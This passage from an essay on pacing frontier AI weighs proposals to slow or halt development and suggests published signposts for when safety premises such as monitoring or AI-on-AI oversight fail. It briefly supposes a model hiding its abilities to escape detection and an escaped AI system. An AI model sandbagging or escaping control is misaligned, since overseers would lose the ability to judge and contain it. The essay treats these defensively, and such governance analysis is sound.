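The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement doesn't test whether that modelling is right.

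Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping or pausing development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for years without an agreement with China. Amodei's shorter delays might be enough if AI speeds up safety research as much as the companies hope, but that is one of the premises a delay is supposed to protect people from relying on.

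In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A pace that depends on one company's judgement is also easy to reverse.

Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, would go much further. They think the world should eventually halt frontier AI development, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. There isn't enough political support for this, so they mainly ask governments to build the ability to halt before they need it. This "Off Switch", as they call it, would combine legal powers, institutions and technical means of finding and stopping dangerous projects anywhere in the world. People who doubt that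 a halt will ever be necessary could still want the switch, for instance to deal with an escaped AI system.

While a halt held, nobody would have to rely on good behaviour carrying over to more capable models, or on AI to oversee its successors. It would depend on other premises instead:

- Political agreement. Barnett and Scher consider getting key decision-makers to support the switch the most difficult hurdle. The United States might be able to pause alone for a while if it had a large enough lead, but otherwise China would have to pause at the same time.
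- Verification. Governments would have to know that nobody was cheating. Advanced AI currently needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, and few companies make them. That could change if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed or more countries learned to make them.

A halt may also depend on detection. Barnett and Scher leave open which abilities or behaviours should trigger one, and warn that it will fail if it comes too late. If governments wait for a bad test result, a model that hides its abilities could make them wait too long. They could limit computing power instead, since officials can count chips without trusting a model's behaviour. Lifland's group favours limiting the computing power used for AI research over blocking models above a capability threshold. But as algorithms improve, a limit that is safe this year may be too high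 next year, and someone will have to judge how dangerous smaller projects have become.

A long halt would mean years without better medicines and other benefits that more advanced AI might bring. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of harmful political lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as moderate, and acknowledge that someone could abuse the switch. A slower pace has wider support than a halt. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics called them naive about China and asked why they didn't stop the work themselves.

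### Deciding in advance when a premise has failed

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called *assumption-based planning* for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are essential and likely to fail. For each of these they choose a *signpost*, an event that would show the assumption was failing. They also choose actions that might keep the assumption true, and prepare other actions in case it proves false.

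The companies' capability thresholds already work rather like signposts, but they show when a model has become dangerous, not when the plan for dealing with it has stopped working. For some of the shared premises, a company could publish commitments like these:

| Premise | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring can detect danger | Auditors miss more than one in five faults that another team has planted in models | Treat new models as dangerous until a different method gives good evidence that they aren't |
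| Progress leaves time to respond | A new model is ready before staff have finished assessing the last one | Start no further training until they finish |
| AI can oversee AI | People who recheck a random sample find serious errors that AI reviewers approved | Limit AI research to what people can check |
| Good behaviour carries over | A model does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones | Restrict its access to tools and networks |
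| Managers act on warnings | Managers raise an alert level after a model has reached it | Require outside approval for the next release |

A signpost must not depend on the premise it is meant to check. Reassuring test results can't show that the tests work, but planting faults can, because whoever planted them knows what the auditors should find. The response to a signpost should not depend on that premise either. If a company found that its AI reviewers were unreliable, adding more of them would help little.

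This method makes a company less likely to keep relying on a premise after it has failed, though it doesn't remove any of the premises by itself. It demands little of the company until a signpost appears. The company then has to delay a model or restrict a profitable product, and its managers may argue that the signpost was badly chosen. Publishing the list would make that harder. It would also give competitors and lawyers a record of any promises the company broke, which may be why companies prefer vaguer commitments.

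### The case for a common minimum

A company that designs its own safeguards may design worse ones. Suppose three companies' plans have a 5%, 10% and 40% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 49%. More independence wouldn't reduce it, because the failures are already independent. A minimum standard that lowered the worst plan's chance of failing to 10% would reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 23%, even if the other two companies changed nothing.

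Gray Swan's tests found very large differences between models, and making the careful developers less alike would not improve the weakest models. A small company is better off copying a classifier that others have tested for years than inventing its own. These are good reasons to support the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, despite the danger that it will spread its own mistakes.

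If the standard prescribes a particular test, every company will share that test's blind spots. It could instead require a result, such as finding nine out of ten planted faults, and let each company choose its methods. It could also require two methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Someone independent would have to keep inventing new faults, because companies would soon learn to find the old ones.
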